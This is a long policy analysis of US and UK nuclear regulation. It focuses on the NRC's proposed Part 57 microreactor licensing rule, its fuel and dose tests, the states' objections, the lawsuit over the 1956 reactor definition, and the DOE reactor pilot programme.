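Suppose 1,000 people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million from a reactor, and a new filter would halve that risk for 60 years. On average, the filter would prevent 0.03 deaths. If the operator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £60,000. Even if it were willing to spend ten times the benefit, it could refuse a filter that cost more than £600,000. A real assessment would also count the avoided cost of evacuation and contaminated land, which could be much larger.

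Critics say the industry often spends far more than such a calculation would justify. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government appointed in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton, concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too complex, slow and risk-averse, with costs out of proportion to the benefits. Its final report in November 2025 made 47 recommendations, including the creation of a single commission to lead on regulatory decisions. Its best-known example was the set of measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station, which cost around £700 million.

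The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days, and ONR welcomed the report. Conservation groups opposed the proposed changes to habitat protection and disputed the evidence about fish.

The taskforce criticised radiation safety practice more than the legal test, which already allows an operator to refuse a grossly disproportionate expense. But the operator has to prove its case, and an argument with the regulator can cost more than the equipment. Officials also risk less blame for asking too much than for missing a danger. A firm rule that operators may stop reducing risk at the basic safety objective would save effort, but the accuracy of the risk calculation would matter much more.

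The United States is moving in that direction for radiation protection. In July 2026, the NRC separately proposed removing the "as low as is reasonably achievable" standard from all its regulations and relying on explicit dose limits, Power Magazine reported.

### When a small risk means missing knowledge

A new type of reactor has little operating history, so analysts have to estimate failure rates from similar equipment, computer models and expert judgement. If they overlook a way for the reactor to fail, the calculated risk will be too low.

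In the invented reactor, passive cooling fails 1 time in 1,000. Engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence from tests alone. After 60 successful tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 20. At that rate, the 50 rem accident would happen once in 20,000 years. Its dose would exceed the target of about 39 rem at that frequency, so 60 successful tests can't show that the plant meets its target.

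The multiplication is also valid only if the two cooling systems fail independently. Suppose that 1 in 10 failures of the powered system had a cause, such as a flood, that also blocked the passive one. The 50 rem accident, with twice the target dose, would then happen about once in 10,000 years, 100 times as often as originally calculated.

Developers reply that some safety features follow from basic physics. Caroline DeWitte, a co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, complained to Kaufman in *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* that the NRC makes designers assume even passive features can fail. "Is it reasonable to assume metal is not metal anymore?" she asked. Her point about the material is fair, and it is a good reason not to give passive features the same failure rate as pumps. But a passive system also depends on its shape, its welds and a clear path for the heat, and any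 of these can differ from the drawings.

The NRC takes a similar view of ageing in its July proposal. It rejected PRA for licence renewals in 1995 because it doubted the data and models, but now considers both good enough for voluntary use. It still warns that a good record for passive components does not guarantee their performance over a longer life, and it would not let operators skip ageing reviews because of that record alone. Parts with no operating experience would warrant more caution than these components, which have decades of it.

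One commenter on Part 53 objected that new designs lacked the operating experience for a useful PRA. The NRC answered that not knowing how a plant could fail would be a fundamental problem under any licensing rules. This is true, but some rules depend on that knowledge more than others. A bounding accident analysis doesn't use failure rates, so a wrong estimate of how often a pump fails can't affect it.

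Part 53 partly protects against bad estimates. Applicants must address uncertainty and analyse design-basis accidents conservatively, and they can't rely on a single engineered feature or human action to deal with other accidents. The Breakthrough Institute considers this last restriction outdated and argues that it can add complexity without reducing risk much. That may be true for a mature design, but a second layer of protection is worth having on a first reactor because nobody can yet calculate its value reliably.

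Reviewers also need to tell a well-supported risk estimate from a guess. The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), released for comment in August, is meant to help them evaluate PRAs and the newer alternatives. Outsiders will find this harder because applicants only have to submit a description of the risk assessment. One commenter warned that the public would be unable to check its accuracy, and the NRC replied that it would put the information behind its decisions on the record.

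The five-yearly updates should improve the estimates as reactors start to operate. Some corrections will be easy, such as testing a valve more often, but enlarging an emergency zone will be much harder after people have built homes next to the fence.

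## The American licensing rule for microreactors

Research reactor operators get simpler rules if they show that even a bad accident would do little harm. The proposed Part 57 would offer a similar arrangement to companies that want to sell power. A design would have to stay within limits on accident dose and fuel, and have six specified attributes. The developer could then use shorter procedures and choose many of its own technical standards. A company whose design did not qualify could still apply under Part 50, 52 or 53.

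The NRC expects microreactors to supply remote communities, military bases, factories and disaster areas. Their fuels range from conventional assemblies to liquid salt, and their coolants include water, helium, sodium and lead. All of them would be commercial reactors under section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act, so they are not covered by Congress's instruction to impose the minimum of regulation on research and medical reactors. Low hazard is therefore the only basis for giving them lighter rules.

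Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until 23 February 2026 to propose a rule and until 23 November to finalize it. The agency announced the proposal on 24 April, two months late, published it on 1 May (91 FR 23628) and took comments until 15 June. *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh described the new framework as one of several designed for "safety, scale, and speed".

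Part 57 was apparently still a proposal on 22 October, judging by an NRC announcement that Newsroom America carried. It is unclear whether the agency met the November deadline or what it has changed since May, so the provisions described here are from the May proposal. Congress set its own, later deadline in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires the NRC to have its approach to microreactors in its rules by July 2027.

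### What a design must pass

An applicant would first have to show that a bounding accident, either an MHA or an MCA, would give nobody outside the site more than 1 rem. How hard this is depends mostly on the fuel. If the Davis figures are scaled up, a 15 MW microreactor with the same building and distance to the fence would pass only if less than about 0.005% of the iodine, krypton and xenon escaped from its fuel. Moving the fence a few hundred metres further out could raise the permitted fraction more than tenfold.

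Many developers rely on a fuel called TRISO, made of tiny uranium kernels coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. Each particle holds in its own fission products, so much of the safety case depends on how well the manufacturer makes the coatings.

The reactor could also contain no more than 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium in total. Finally, the applicant would have to show that the design has six attributes:

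- **Reactivity control.** The reactor can shut down quickly and stay shut down, and its power falls by itself when the temperature rises. If a factory loads the fuel, built-in features prevent an unplanned chain reaction.
- **Heat removal.** Highly reliable passive systems keep the reactor cool after shutdown, even after an earthquake or a loss of power.
- **Fission product retention.** Temperatures and pressures stay well below what the fuel, the vessel and the other barriers can withstand.
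- **Shielding.** Durable shielding protects workers and the public, including during transport.
- **Control of effluents.** Routine releases stay within the limits, and the operator can monitor them.
- **Security by design.** Where possible, the design itself protects against attack, with less reliance on procedures.

The NRC's explanation of these attributes contains no numbers, so reviewers would have to decide what "well below" or "highly reliable" means for each design. The applicant could support its claims with analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these, so analysis alone could in principle be enough for a reactor that nobody has built.

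The proposal has no power limit and does not define a microreactor. Congress used the term in another law for advanced reactors of up to 50 MW of electricity. The NRC preferred criteria based on how a reactor behaves, because a design with strong inherent safety may deserve the lighter rules at a higher power. This is a fair reason to avoid a low power limit, but having no power limit makes the proposal rely more on the fuel limit, the only one of these tests that an outsider can easily check.

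### Where the 10-tonne limit comes from

The fuel limit is meant to exclude large reactors that could pass the dose test by having a very large site. Existing NRC rules require large reactors to have backup equipment and severe accident features for accidents worse than those their designers analysed in detail. Part 57 would omit most of these requirements on the grounds that the reactors it covers have less decay heat to remove and less radioactive material to release.

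To choose a number, NRC staff compared the fuel in several kinds of reactor, including small and large water-cooled reactors and designs cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt with heat outputs from about 5 to 2,250 MW. They used SCALE, a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to calculate the amounts at the start and end of an operating cycle.

| Reactors in the survey | Fuel at the start of a cycle |
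|---|---|
| Large water-cooled reactors, about 2,600 to 4,400 MW | About 71 to 154 tonnes |
| One large molten salt reactor | About 43 tonnes |
| All the others | 9.3 tonnes or less |

The proposed limit is 0.7 tonnes above the heaviest design in the last group. A limit of 15 or 40 tonnes would have sorted the surveyed reactors the same way. The NRC found that designs below the limit tended to have passive cooling and other favourable features, but it did not explain why a severe accident would be acceptable with 10 tonnes of fuel and unacceptable with 12. The staff appear to have set the limit to fit existing designs rather than deriving it from a level of harm.

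As a starting point, a regulator could still reasonably put the line in the survey's wide gap between 10 and 43 tonnes, because the reactors on either side differ in ways that matter. But the survey gives little guidance on future designs that fall within that gap, and it cannot show that every future design below 10 tonnes will share the good features of the ones the staff examined.

The weight of the fuel is also a poor guide to its contents. Part 57 would allow uranium enriched to just under 20%. Ten tonnes of such fuel contains almost 2 tonnes of uranium-235, about four times as much as 10 tonnes enriched to 5%. A developer whose design is slightly too heavy could meet the limit by using less uranium at a higher enrichment, without reducing the reactor's power or the amount of fission products it contains.

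#### Measuring how fast the core heats up

The alternative on which the NRC asked for comments, the adiabatic heating rate, assumes that no heat escapes from the core:

Heating rate = decay heat ÷ heat capacity

Two invented reactors show how much the choice of test could matter. Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm the core and the material around it by one degree. The decay heat is for one hour after shutdown, following a year at full power.

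| | Compact reactor | Graphite reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 600 MW | 30 MW |
| Fuel | 9 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| Decay heat | 6 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Heat capacity | 6 MJ per °C | 90 MJ per °C |
| Heating rate | 1°C per second | 12°C per hour |
| Under the 10-tonne limit? | Yes | No |

Only the compact reactor meets the fuel limit, even though it would heat up 300 times as fast as the other. It might still fail the requirements on passive cooling or accident dose. But the fuel limit is meant to protect against errors in the applicant's analysis of cooling and dose, and here it would allow the reactor that gives operators far less time to act.

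A heating rate is harder to check, though, because the applicant and the NRC would have to agree on how long after shutdown to measure it and which materials to count. A limit on the heating rate would also address only one of the NRC's two reasons for having a limit. A very large reactor with enough graphite could heat up slowly and still contain as many fission products as a conventional power station. A better test might combine the heating rate with a cap on the radioactive inventory, which depends on power and running time. Such a cap would be almost as simple as a weight limit and more closely related to the hazard.

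Several people at public meetings in July 2025 asked the NRC to drop the fuel limit and rely on the 1 rem test alone. This would solve the problem of low-power reactors with heavy fuel, but only the six attributes would then keep out a large reactor on a large site. Their argument is a good reason to replace the fuel limit with a different second test, but a weaker reason to have none.

The fuel limit also applies to each reactor separately. Ten reactors with 9 tonnes of fuel each would hold 90 tonnes, more than the smallest fuel load among the large water-cooled reactors in the survey. The applicant would have to propose limits on the number and arrangement of reactors at the site, and analyse how work on one could endanger another. If the reactors shared safety equipment, the applicant would also have to explain what it must do for all of them.

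### What a qualifying design gains

#### One application for many reactors

The traditional two-step route lets a company begin building before it has finished the design. Under Part 57, a company would submit the final design at the start, in a joint application for a construction permit and the operating licences. The NRC would carry out one safety review and might hold only one hearing. Before start-up, it would check that the builder had followed the approved design.

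This sequence answers part of Justice Douglas's objection to the Lake Erie permit. The NRC would examine the complete design before the company had spent most of the money, so the agency would be under less pressure to accept a poor one. A company reusing an approved design could start some construction even earlier, under a general licence and at its own risk.

An application could cover any number of reactors of essentially the same design, at several named sites or anywhere within a large area. For an area, the applicant would supply maps, any restrictions on location, and a procedure for checking that a spot is suitable. The applicant would also need plans for used fuel and decommissioning. The NRC thinks a reactor could then be licensed to run within days of the company choosing a site, if there was little to build. *Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's summary of the rule, states that these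 areas could include population centres.

The applicant could also ask for "generic finality", which means that questions settled in one proceeding stay settled in later ones. The next company to use the design would have to address only matters specific to its own site and organisation. Most of the savings from mass production should come from this, since reviewers gain little from checking the same shutdown system repeatedly.

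People who might live near a later reactor would need to take part in the first case, possibly years before anyone proposed a site near them. The NRC would let them ask to intervene on the generic questions. But few people check the Federal Register for reactor applications in other states, and the NRC asked whether a single Federal Register notice would be enough for a large area.

A manufacturer could also get a licence to build, fuel and test reactors in a factory before shipping them. Some fuelled reactors may not pass the standard tests for a transport package, so Part 57 would allow applicants to use a risk assessment instead. The NRC asked whether transportable microreactors need different limits on radiation during shipping. The normal limit at the surface of a package is 200 millirem an hour, or 1,000 under special arrangements.

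#### Standards chosen by the applicant

Part 57 would replace many fixed requirements with choices that the applicant has to justify.

| Subject | What the applicant could do | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Use an industry programme, much as research reactors do | How the programme covers safety-related equipment |
| Codes and standards | Choose its own, including foreign ones new to the NRC | That each one is applicable, adequate and sufficient |
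| Definitions | Redefine terms such as "safety-related" | That its safety analysis supports the change |
| Site studies | Reuse data from government bodies or others | That the data meet NRC quality standards |
| Environmental review | Use an exclusion from the usual assessment or impact statement | That the project meets the exclusion's conditions |

The change to quality assurance is meant to widen the pool of suppliers. The number qualified to make nuclear-grade parts has fallen for decades, and new reactors will compete with existing plants for those that remain. An ordinary industrial supplier may be able to make a good valve but unwilling to maintain a special quality programme for a few orders a year. However, in a factory that makes hundreds of identical reactors, a weak programme could allow the same defect into every one.

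Letting applicants redefine terms needs particular care, because a definition can decide which rules apply. If an applicant narrows the meaning of "safety-related", fewer components need the strictest treatment. The NRC would review the new definition with the rest of the application, but outsiders would find it harder to compare designs that define the same term differently.

#### Running the reactor with fewer people

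The operator would not need an emergency planning zone, or the dose calculation that the NRC's 2023 rule uses to set one. The NRC considers preplanned evacuation or sheltering unnecessary for reactors that pass the entry tests. The operator would still need an emergency plan and arrangements for support from local responders. Lyman's objection to the 2023 rule is stronger here, since even a design with no operating history would have no zone.

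Applicants could also propose to operate a reactor remotely or without human intervention. The NRC calls this a "paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow it. Canada's experience with the SLOWPOKE-2 gives some support for unattended operation, but that reactor produces 20 kW and has a strict limit on excess reactivity. A microreactor could be a thousand times more powerful, and applicants would need to show separately that its cooling and controls are safe.

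Remote control also gives hackers a possible way in. Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme whose protections depend on how much damage an attack could do. The rules for research reactors do not require such a programme.

The dose limit is higher for sabotage than for accidents. The applicant would assess an attack by the kind of adversary that NRC rules describe, assuming that nobody limits the damage. If the off-site dose stayed below 25 rem, the plant might not need a physical security programme against sabotage, though it would still have to protect its fuel from theft. A reactor could therefore meet the 1 rem test for accidents even if an attack on it could give a neighbour 20 rem. The NRC accepts 25 rem in other siting analyses, but people near a lightly guarded reactor with no emergency zone may reasonably ask why the limit is so much higher for an attack.

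The NRC expects to rely on targeted inspections and reviews of plant performance rather than station a full-time inspector at each of these plants. Resident inspectors at hundreds of small sites would be very expensive, and they might have little to watch at an automated plant, although they would have much more to learn at the first few reactors of a new design.

Some licensees could design their own programme for drug and alcohol testing. According to the NRC, they would qualify if the reactor needs no operator action to keep the dose within 1 rem, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above that limit. Because either condition is enough, a reactor that needs no operator action could qualify even if a technician could cause a higher dose by reassembling a valve incorrectly. Requiring both conditions would close this gap.

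The NRC's alternative drug and alcohol programme for Part 57 plants would require new workers to take a drug test no more than 14 days before getting unescorted access, and staff to avoid alcohol for at least five hours before arriving at work. Plants would also have to collect each urine or saliva sample in two parts, so that a worker could challenge a result by having the second part tested. The NRC has reason to keep such detailed rules where human error matters, since attempts to cheat the test have made up about a third of drug-testing violations every year since 2016.

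### Six months and billions of dollars

The NRC hopes to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. The executive order allows up to 18 months for any new reactor. The shorter target assumes that the application is complete, reviewers need no more information, the company builds the reactor on time, and any legal challenges end quickly.

These assumptions are reasonable for the fiftieth copy of an approved design but optimistic for the first. Reviewers of a new design nearly always have questions, and some are important. At the Davis reactor, a reviewer's question led the operator to correct 12 years of dose figures. If managers treat each request for information as a threat to the schedule, reviewers may stop asking questions.

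A new rule on contested hearings should speed up the legal part of licensing. The NRC finalised it at the end of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings often used to take years. Under the new rule, they will follow one of three tracks, depending on how complex the application is. The agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Hearings will also start soon after the NRC accepts an issue for argument, without waiting for the staff to complete their technical review.

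Even so, a contested case that takes a year would use up all the time allowed by the microreactor target. The NRC asked whether Part 57 applications that rely on an approved design should go on the fastest track. That track would suit a case about a site issue such as flooding, but an opponent who has to study an unfamiliar reactor and find an expert witness needs more time.

The NRC's draft analysis estimates total savings for industry and the agency at $3.76 billion with a 7% discount rate, or $11.84 billion with a 3% rate. It assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years, an average of 56 a year. The savings per applicant are about $1.7 million at 7% and $5.3 million at 3%.

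The large difference between the totals suggests that the NRC expects most of the savings to come late. If they were spread evenly over 40 years, the total at 3% would be about 1.7 times the total at 7%, but it is more than three times as large. The same ratio would result if all the savings came in a single year, 30 years from now. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a large microreactor industry existing in the 2050s. Without one, most of the savings would disappear, although the rule could still be worthwhile for the first few companies.

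The comparison may also overstate the savings from Part 57. The NRC attributes the savings to fewer requests for exemptions. In the proposal's environmental assessment, it describes the alternative as licensing under Parts 50 and 52, which it wrote for large water-cooled reactors. But Part 53, which was also meant to reduce the need for exemptions, came into force two days before the NRC published the proposal. If the savings estimate uses the older rules as its baseline, it includes some savings that developers could already get from Part 53.

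### The states' objections

In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia asked the NRC to reconsider much of the proposal. They accept that new technologies need new licensing routes, but think the agency is giving up its main job of setting objective standards. They warn that an applicant could choose its own definitions, quality programme, design standards and licensing route, leaving outsiders few fixed benchmarks to judge the result against. They want the NRC to set explicit technical parameters for each type of fuel and reactor, and to slow down if it doesn't know enough to write them.

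According to the NRC, an applicant has to justify each standard it chooses, and reviewers have to accept that standard for the particular design. Codes written for water-cooled reactors may not suit a core cooled by liquid metal. Detailed rules for every combination of fuel and coolant would take years to write, and the NRC would have to base many of them on designs that companies later abandon.

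The objection is much stronger when case-by-case judgement is combined with generic finality. When the NRC decides what is adequate for one reactor, it can correct itself in the next case. Under Part 57, a decision about a first reactor with no operating record could bind the proceedings on hundreds of later ones. The NRC could grant finality in stages, settling the well-understood parts of a design at once and the rest after the first units have run for a few years. It has the discretion to do this because it "may" grant finality, but the proposal sets no minimum operating record.

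The attorneys general also describe many of the designs as "largely untested and experimental" and warn that the states would be the first to deal with a radioactive release. Some of the designs use familiar materials, and the NRC has decades of experience with research reactors that have similar safety features. But research reactors usually run at low temperature and pressure with trained staff watching, while a microreactor might run at high temperature for years at a remote site with nobody in the control room. Experience with research reactors is therefore of little help in predicting how a microreactor's materials will age.

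#### Environmental review and costs to the states

The states consider the environmental exclusion illegal. Agencies use exclusions for types of projects that normally have no significant environmental effect, so they don't have to study the same minor effects repeatedly. The NRC expects microreactors to affect their surroundings less than existing plants do, and would attach conditions to the exclusion.

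That expectation is plausible, but there is no record of commercial microreactors to confirm it. The NRC prepares an environmental assessment when it licenses a research reactor, so a company's untried 30 MW power reactor could get less environmental study than a university's 1 MW reactor. Assessing the first few reactors of each type in the ordinary way would cost little compared with building them, and would give the NRC much better evidence for excluding the rest from assessment.

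The attorneys general also object that the NRC counted savings for industry and for itself but no costs to states, tribes or local governments. Local fire and police services would have to prepare for reactors they have never dealt with. States would have more shipments of fuelled reactors, and more sites would hold used fuel with no permanent place to send it. The attorneys general add that the proposal does not explain how manufacturers, builders and operators would share liability for an accident. A complete analysis would include both these costs and the benefits to states, such as electricity for remote towns.

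Their claim that the NRC considered no alternative except doing nothing is weaker, because the proposal explains why the agency decided against amending Part 50, Part 52, Part 53 or the rules for research reactors. The NRC rejected Part 52, for example, partly because hearings on the final construction checks could delay a licence. However, the environmental assessment compares the rule only with taking no action.

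### One reactor or thousands

Part 57 would judge a design mainly by the harm one reactor could cause to a person at the worst spot outside the fence. If the NRC's forecast is right, there could be thousands of these reactors. That many would change the risk to the country as a whole, even though the number makes little difference to someone who lives beside only one.

Even a large fleet would do little harm if its accidents stayed within the 1 rem limit. Suppose an accident exposed 10,000 people to an average of 0.05 rem each. On the usual assumption that each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, the accident would eventually cause 0.25 deaths on average. If 2,235 reactors were operating, one for each expected applicant, and each had such an accident once in 10,000 years, the fleet would have an accident every four or five years and cause one death about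 every 18 years.

A fleet of small reactors isn't necessarily more dangerous than a few large ones. It would take 200 reactors of 15 MW to replace one of 3,000 MW. If every reactor had the same chance of an accident and released the same share of its fission products, accidents would be 200 times as frequent but each would release 1/200 as much, so the total expected release would be the same. Smaller releases are usually easier to manage, although each accident would still need its own clean-up and investigation.

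The bigger danger is an accident that the analysis missed. By the same scaling from the Davis figures, if 1% of the iodine, krypton and xenon escaped from the fuel of a 15 MW reactor, someone at a nearby fence could receive about 200 rem. The fuel limit would not prevent this, because such a reactor could easily contain less than 10 tonnes of fuel.

#### When every reactor has the same flaw

Mass production makes an overlooked type of accident more serious because all the reactors share a design. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and that a reactor has a serious accident on average once in 100,000 years if the design is sound, or once in 1,000 years if it is flawed. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk from one reactor is about 1 in 50,000 a year, which might well look acceptable.

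For a fleet of 2,000 identical reactors, this average describes neither possibility. If the design is sound, the country can expect one serious accident in 50 years. If it is flawed, the country can expect about two a year until someone finds the cause. The NRC might then have to shut down the whole fleet, and remote towns and military bases would lose power at the same time. A regulator can tolerate this uncertainty for one reactor, but for the whole fleet it means a 1% chance of a national crisis.

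Standardisation also makes flaws easier to find and fix. A thousand reactors of the same design gain a thousand years of operating experience every year, and when a problem appears at one site, operators can look for it at the others. Under Part 57, once the NRC approved an improvement to a manufacturer's design, operators could often adopt it without applying separately. The NRC could also order any change needed for adequate protection, but would find it harder to impose other improvements on reactors that already had licences.

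The simplest precaution would be to limit the number of reactors of each new design until the first ones have run for several years. But a limit alone would reveal little. Fifty reactors running for four years would provide 200 reactor-years of experience, and a design with the flaw in this example would have only an 18% chance of a serious accident in that time. The NRC would have to learn from smaller signs, such as leaks, unexpected temperatures and parts that wear out early. To find more of them, it could place resident inspectors at the first few sites and require every operator to report such problems. It could withdraw both measures once the design had a good operating record.

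## Exemptions, general licences and reactors authorised by other agencies

Part 57 would shorten the route to a licence, but every reactor would still need one. Several states and companies argue that the smallest reactors should not need an NRC licence at all. The NRC can already exempt a company from a particular rule, and Part 57 would keep that power. The states and companies want a much broader change that would leave the NRC with no authority to license a whole class of reactors.

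### What counts as a utilization facility

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence only for equipment that fits its definition of a utilization facility. Equipment fits if the Commission determines by rule that it can use enough special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium) to matter for national defence and security, or that it can use such material in a way that affects public health and safety. The definition also covers important components designed for such equipment.

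A 1946 law had covered any device capable of using fissionable material. According to the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025), the Atomic Energy Commission welcomed the narrower wording that Congress drafted in 1954 and wrote in a memo that it saw no need to license "certain small reactors". That November, its staff proposed a licensing exemption for production facilities, the parallel category for equipment that makes nuclear material, if they could make less than 100 grams a year. The staff chose this threshold because they thought a weapon required at least 2 kilograms.

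The agency's January 1956 rule contained no threshold. It made every nuclear reactor a utilization facility, except those designed mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, which needed a licence as production facilities. It defined a nuclear reactor as any apparatus, other than a weapon, designed or used to sustain fission in a self-supporting chain reaction. An internal paper from 1955 shows that the agency meant to include research reactors and even "zero power" assemblies. The paper's only explanation was that the agency had considered health, safety and national security. The NRC still uses this definition of a nuclear reactor and would repeat it in Part 57.

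### The lawsuit against the 1956 rule

On 30 December 2024, Texas, Utah and the reactor company Last Energy sued the NRC in a federal court in Texas. A Last Energy spokesperson said the case would decide when a reactor is safe enough to be "below concern for federal licensing" (Nuclear News, *Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation*, 2025). Louisiana, Florida, the Arizona legislature and two more companies, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, had joined the suit by April 2025.

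The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the 1956 definition and make the NRC write a new one. They also want the court to declare that the three companies' proposed reactors, and the university reactors in Texas, Utah and Florida, are not utilization facilities. Operators would still need a licence for their fuel and have to follow state rules.

The plaintiffs argue that Congress changed the wording in 1954 to exclude some equipment, so the agency had to decide which equipment to exclude and explain its decision. Their best example is a 5-watt teaching reactor at Texas A&M University. They also cite a 1990 NRC policy that would have exempted some uses of radioactive material if nobody received more than 0.01 rem a year from each. Congress revoked the policy in 1992, but the NRC maintained that it could still exempt classes of radioactive material.

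According to Law360's *State of Texas et al v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024), the NRC asked the judge in March 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no merit and was in the wrong court. Challenges to NRC licensing orders go directly to a court of appeals. The plaintiffs reply that the 1956 definition is a rule, not an order, and that it determines who needs a licence. They also have to explain why they can challenge a rule almost 70 years old when the time limit is six years. They rely on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that the limit runs from when a rule first injures the plaintiff, and none of the three companies existed before 2019.

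Judge Jeremy Kernodle then paused the case until 29 September 2025, because the two sides had found "potential options for a mutually agreeable resolution", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025). What has happened since is unclear, but the old definition was evidently still in force in May 2026, when the NRC proposed to reuse it.

### Can a reactor be too small to license?

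In the Part 57 proposal, the NRC said it had decided not to exclude any reactors from the definition because, in its view, every reactor passes both tests.

On security, the NRC points out that the Department of Energy controls and accounts for uranium-235 and plutonium in amounts as small as 1 gram. The NRC's own security categories and the IAEA's recommendations apply to enriched uranium containing about 1 kilogram of uranium-235. Any reactor licensed under Part 57 would need more than these amounts to run.

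These figures show that the fuel needs protection, which the plaintiffs do not dispute, but the figures are a poor way to identify a reactor. A subcritical assembly, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, may also hold more than a kilogram of uranium-235, yet the NRC has not typically treated such assemblies as utilization facilities. The NRC does license the Texas A&M reactor, which is of a type that contains only about 0.7 kilograms.

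The safety argument is stronger, because an uncontrolled chain reaction can raise radiation, temperature and pressure very quickly, and a reactor's rated power does not limit the surge. In 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin received a fatal dose at Los Alamos when his screwdriver slipped and a small plutonium core briefly sustained a chain reaction. The burst released about as much energy as a 5-watt reactor produces in five hours.

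Slotin's death supports the NRC's claim that a chain reaction of any size can kill, but he was leaning over an unshielded core, and the Act refers to the safety of the public. A teaching reactor has shielding and a core that limits its own power. The dose at the fence of a 5-watt reactor, scaled from the Davis figures, would be below the yearly dose in the NRC's 1990 policy even if all the iodine, krypton and xenon escaped from the fuel. The policy never covered reactors, and a dose from an accident differs from a routine one, but the plaintiffs have a reasonable case about this reactor.

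Their case for the companies' reactors is much weaker. The complaint describes designs of about 20 MW of electricity, or roughly 60 MW of heat, which is 12 million times the power of the Texas A&M reactor. If 1% of the same elements escaped from the fuel, the dose at a nearby fence could be about 800 rem. Last Energy plans to put its whole nuclear system inside a sealed container with steel walls 12 inches thick, and sees no credible way for radioactive material to get out. That may be true, but the reactor's safety would then depend on the container. Someone has to check the welds and how the decay heat escapes, and an exemption would remove the review that could confirm the container works as claimed.

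The plaintiffs also understate how much the agency changed in 1956. The old law covered any device capable of using fissionable material, whereas the new rule covered only those that sustain a chain reaction and left out laboratory-scale experiments. The agency therefore narrowed the coverage, although it did not set a power threshold. Regulators abroad do not necessarily exempt small reactors either, contrary to what the plaintiffs suggest. Canada licenses the 20 kW SLOWPOKE-2 in the same class as its power stations.

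The lack of explanation in 1956 is a better ground for the lawsuit. Courts usually judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when adopting it, so the NRC's 2026 argument may come too late to save the old rule. But the NRC could adopt the same definition again for the new reasons, and the plaintiffs would have gained very little.

A narrow exemption could still be sensible. The NRC could, for example, exclude reactors of up to 100 W that stay within strict limits on fuel and excess reactivity. At most four of the 31 reactors on Adams's list would qualify, and their universities would save some paperwork. The companies would gain nothing, because any reactor large enough to sell power would be far above the limit and would depend on engineering that needs review.

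According to Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, the states would probably take over regulation if the plaintiffs won a broader exemption, unless Congress acted. Many people in the industry fear that outcome. A company shipping identical reactors to 20 states could face 20 sets of rules, and most states would have to hire people who know how to review a reactor core.

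### General licences

A general licence would be a compromise between an individual licence and no licence. The regulator publishes a set of conditions, and anyone who meets them is licensed without a separate review. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to consider regulating microreactors or their components this way.

The NRC concluded that the law allows general licences for components but not for a whole reactor. Section 109 of the Act permits general licences if the Commission finds in writing that they pose no unreasonable risk to the common defence and security. But it limits them to the second part of the utilization facility definition, which covers "any important component part" designed for a reactor. A complete reactor falls under the first part.

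Part 57 would use this power to let some companies start building early. A company could begin work on safety-related parts before it had a construction permit if it had applied for the permit and the operating licences, and if the NRC had approved the same design before. Much of the other work on the site would need no permission, because Part 57 would count only safety-related and security equipment as "construction". The risk to the public at this stage is small, since a reactor that has never run contains almost no fission products. The company could lose the money it had spent if the NRC later refused the permit.

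The plaintiffs in Texas also cite section 109 as evidence that Congress meant to leave some facilities unlicensed. The section doesn't help them much, because it deals with reactor parts that themselves count as utilization facilities. The NRC's reading is more natural. Oddly, though, it means the agency could perhaps decide that a tiny reactor is outside the definition and stop licensing it altogether, but could not give the same reactor a general licence with conditions on fuel, training and inspection. For a 5-watt teaching reactor, a general licence would be simple and safer than no licence, but Congress would have to amend the Act first.

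### Reactors that other agencies authorise

Some reactors run without an NRC licence because another part of the government is responsible for them. Section 91 of the Act makes an exception for the military, and the Department of Energy authorises reactors in its own laboratories and programmes. Under a 1974 law, however, the NRC must license the department's new demonstration reactors if they supply a utility's grid or are meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. A company that builds a reactor for an army base may therefore need only the military's approval, but it needs an NRC licence to sell the same design to a town.

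A developer in one of the Department of Energy's programmes makes an agreement with the department instead of applying to an independent commission. The department approves the safety documents itself, without an NRC-style hearing or a review by the NRC's advisory committee. It has decades of experience with test reactors, but it also promotes nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the 1974 law separated the two roles and gave licensing to the NRC.

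#### The pilot programme

In June 2025 the department announced a Reactor Pilot Programme to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories. It aimed for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. Five reactors it authorised reached criticality in summer 2026, four of them by the deadline.

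| Reactor | Company | Location | First criticality (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Emery County, Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Lockhart, Texas | 5 August |

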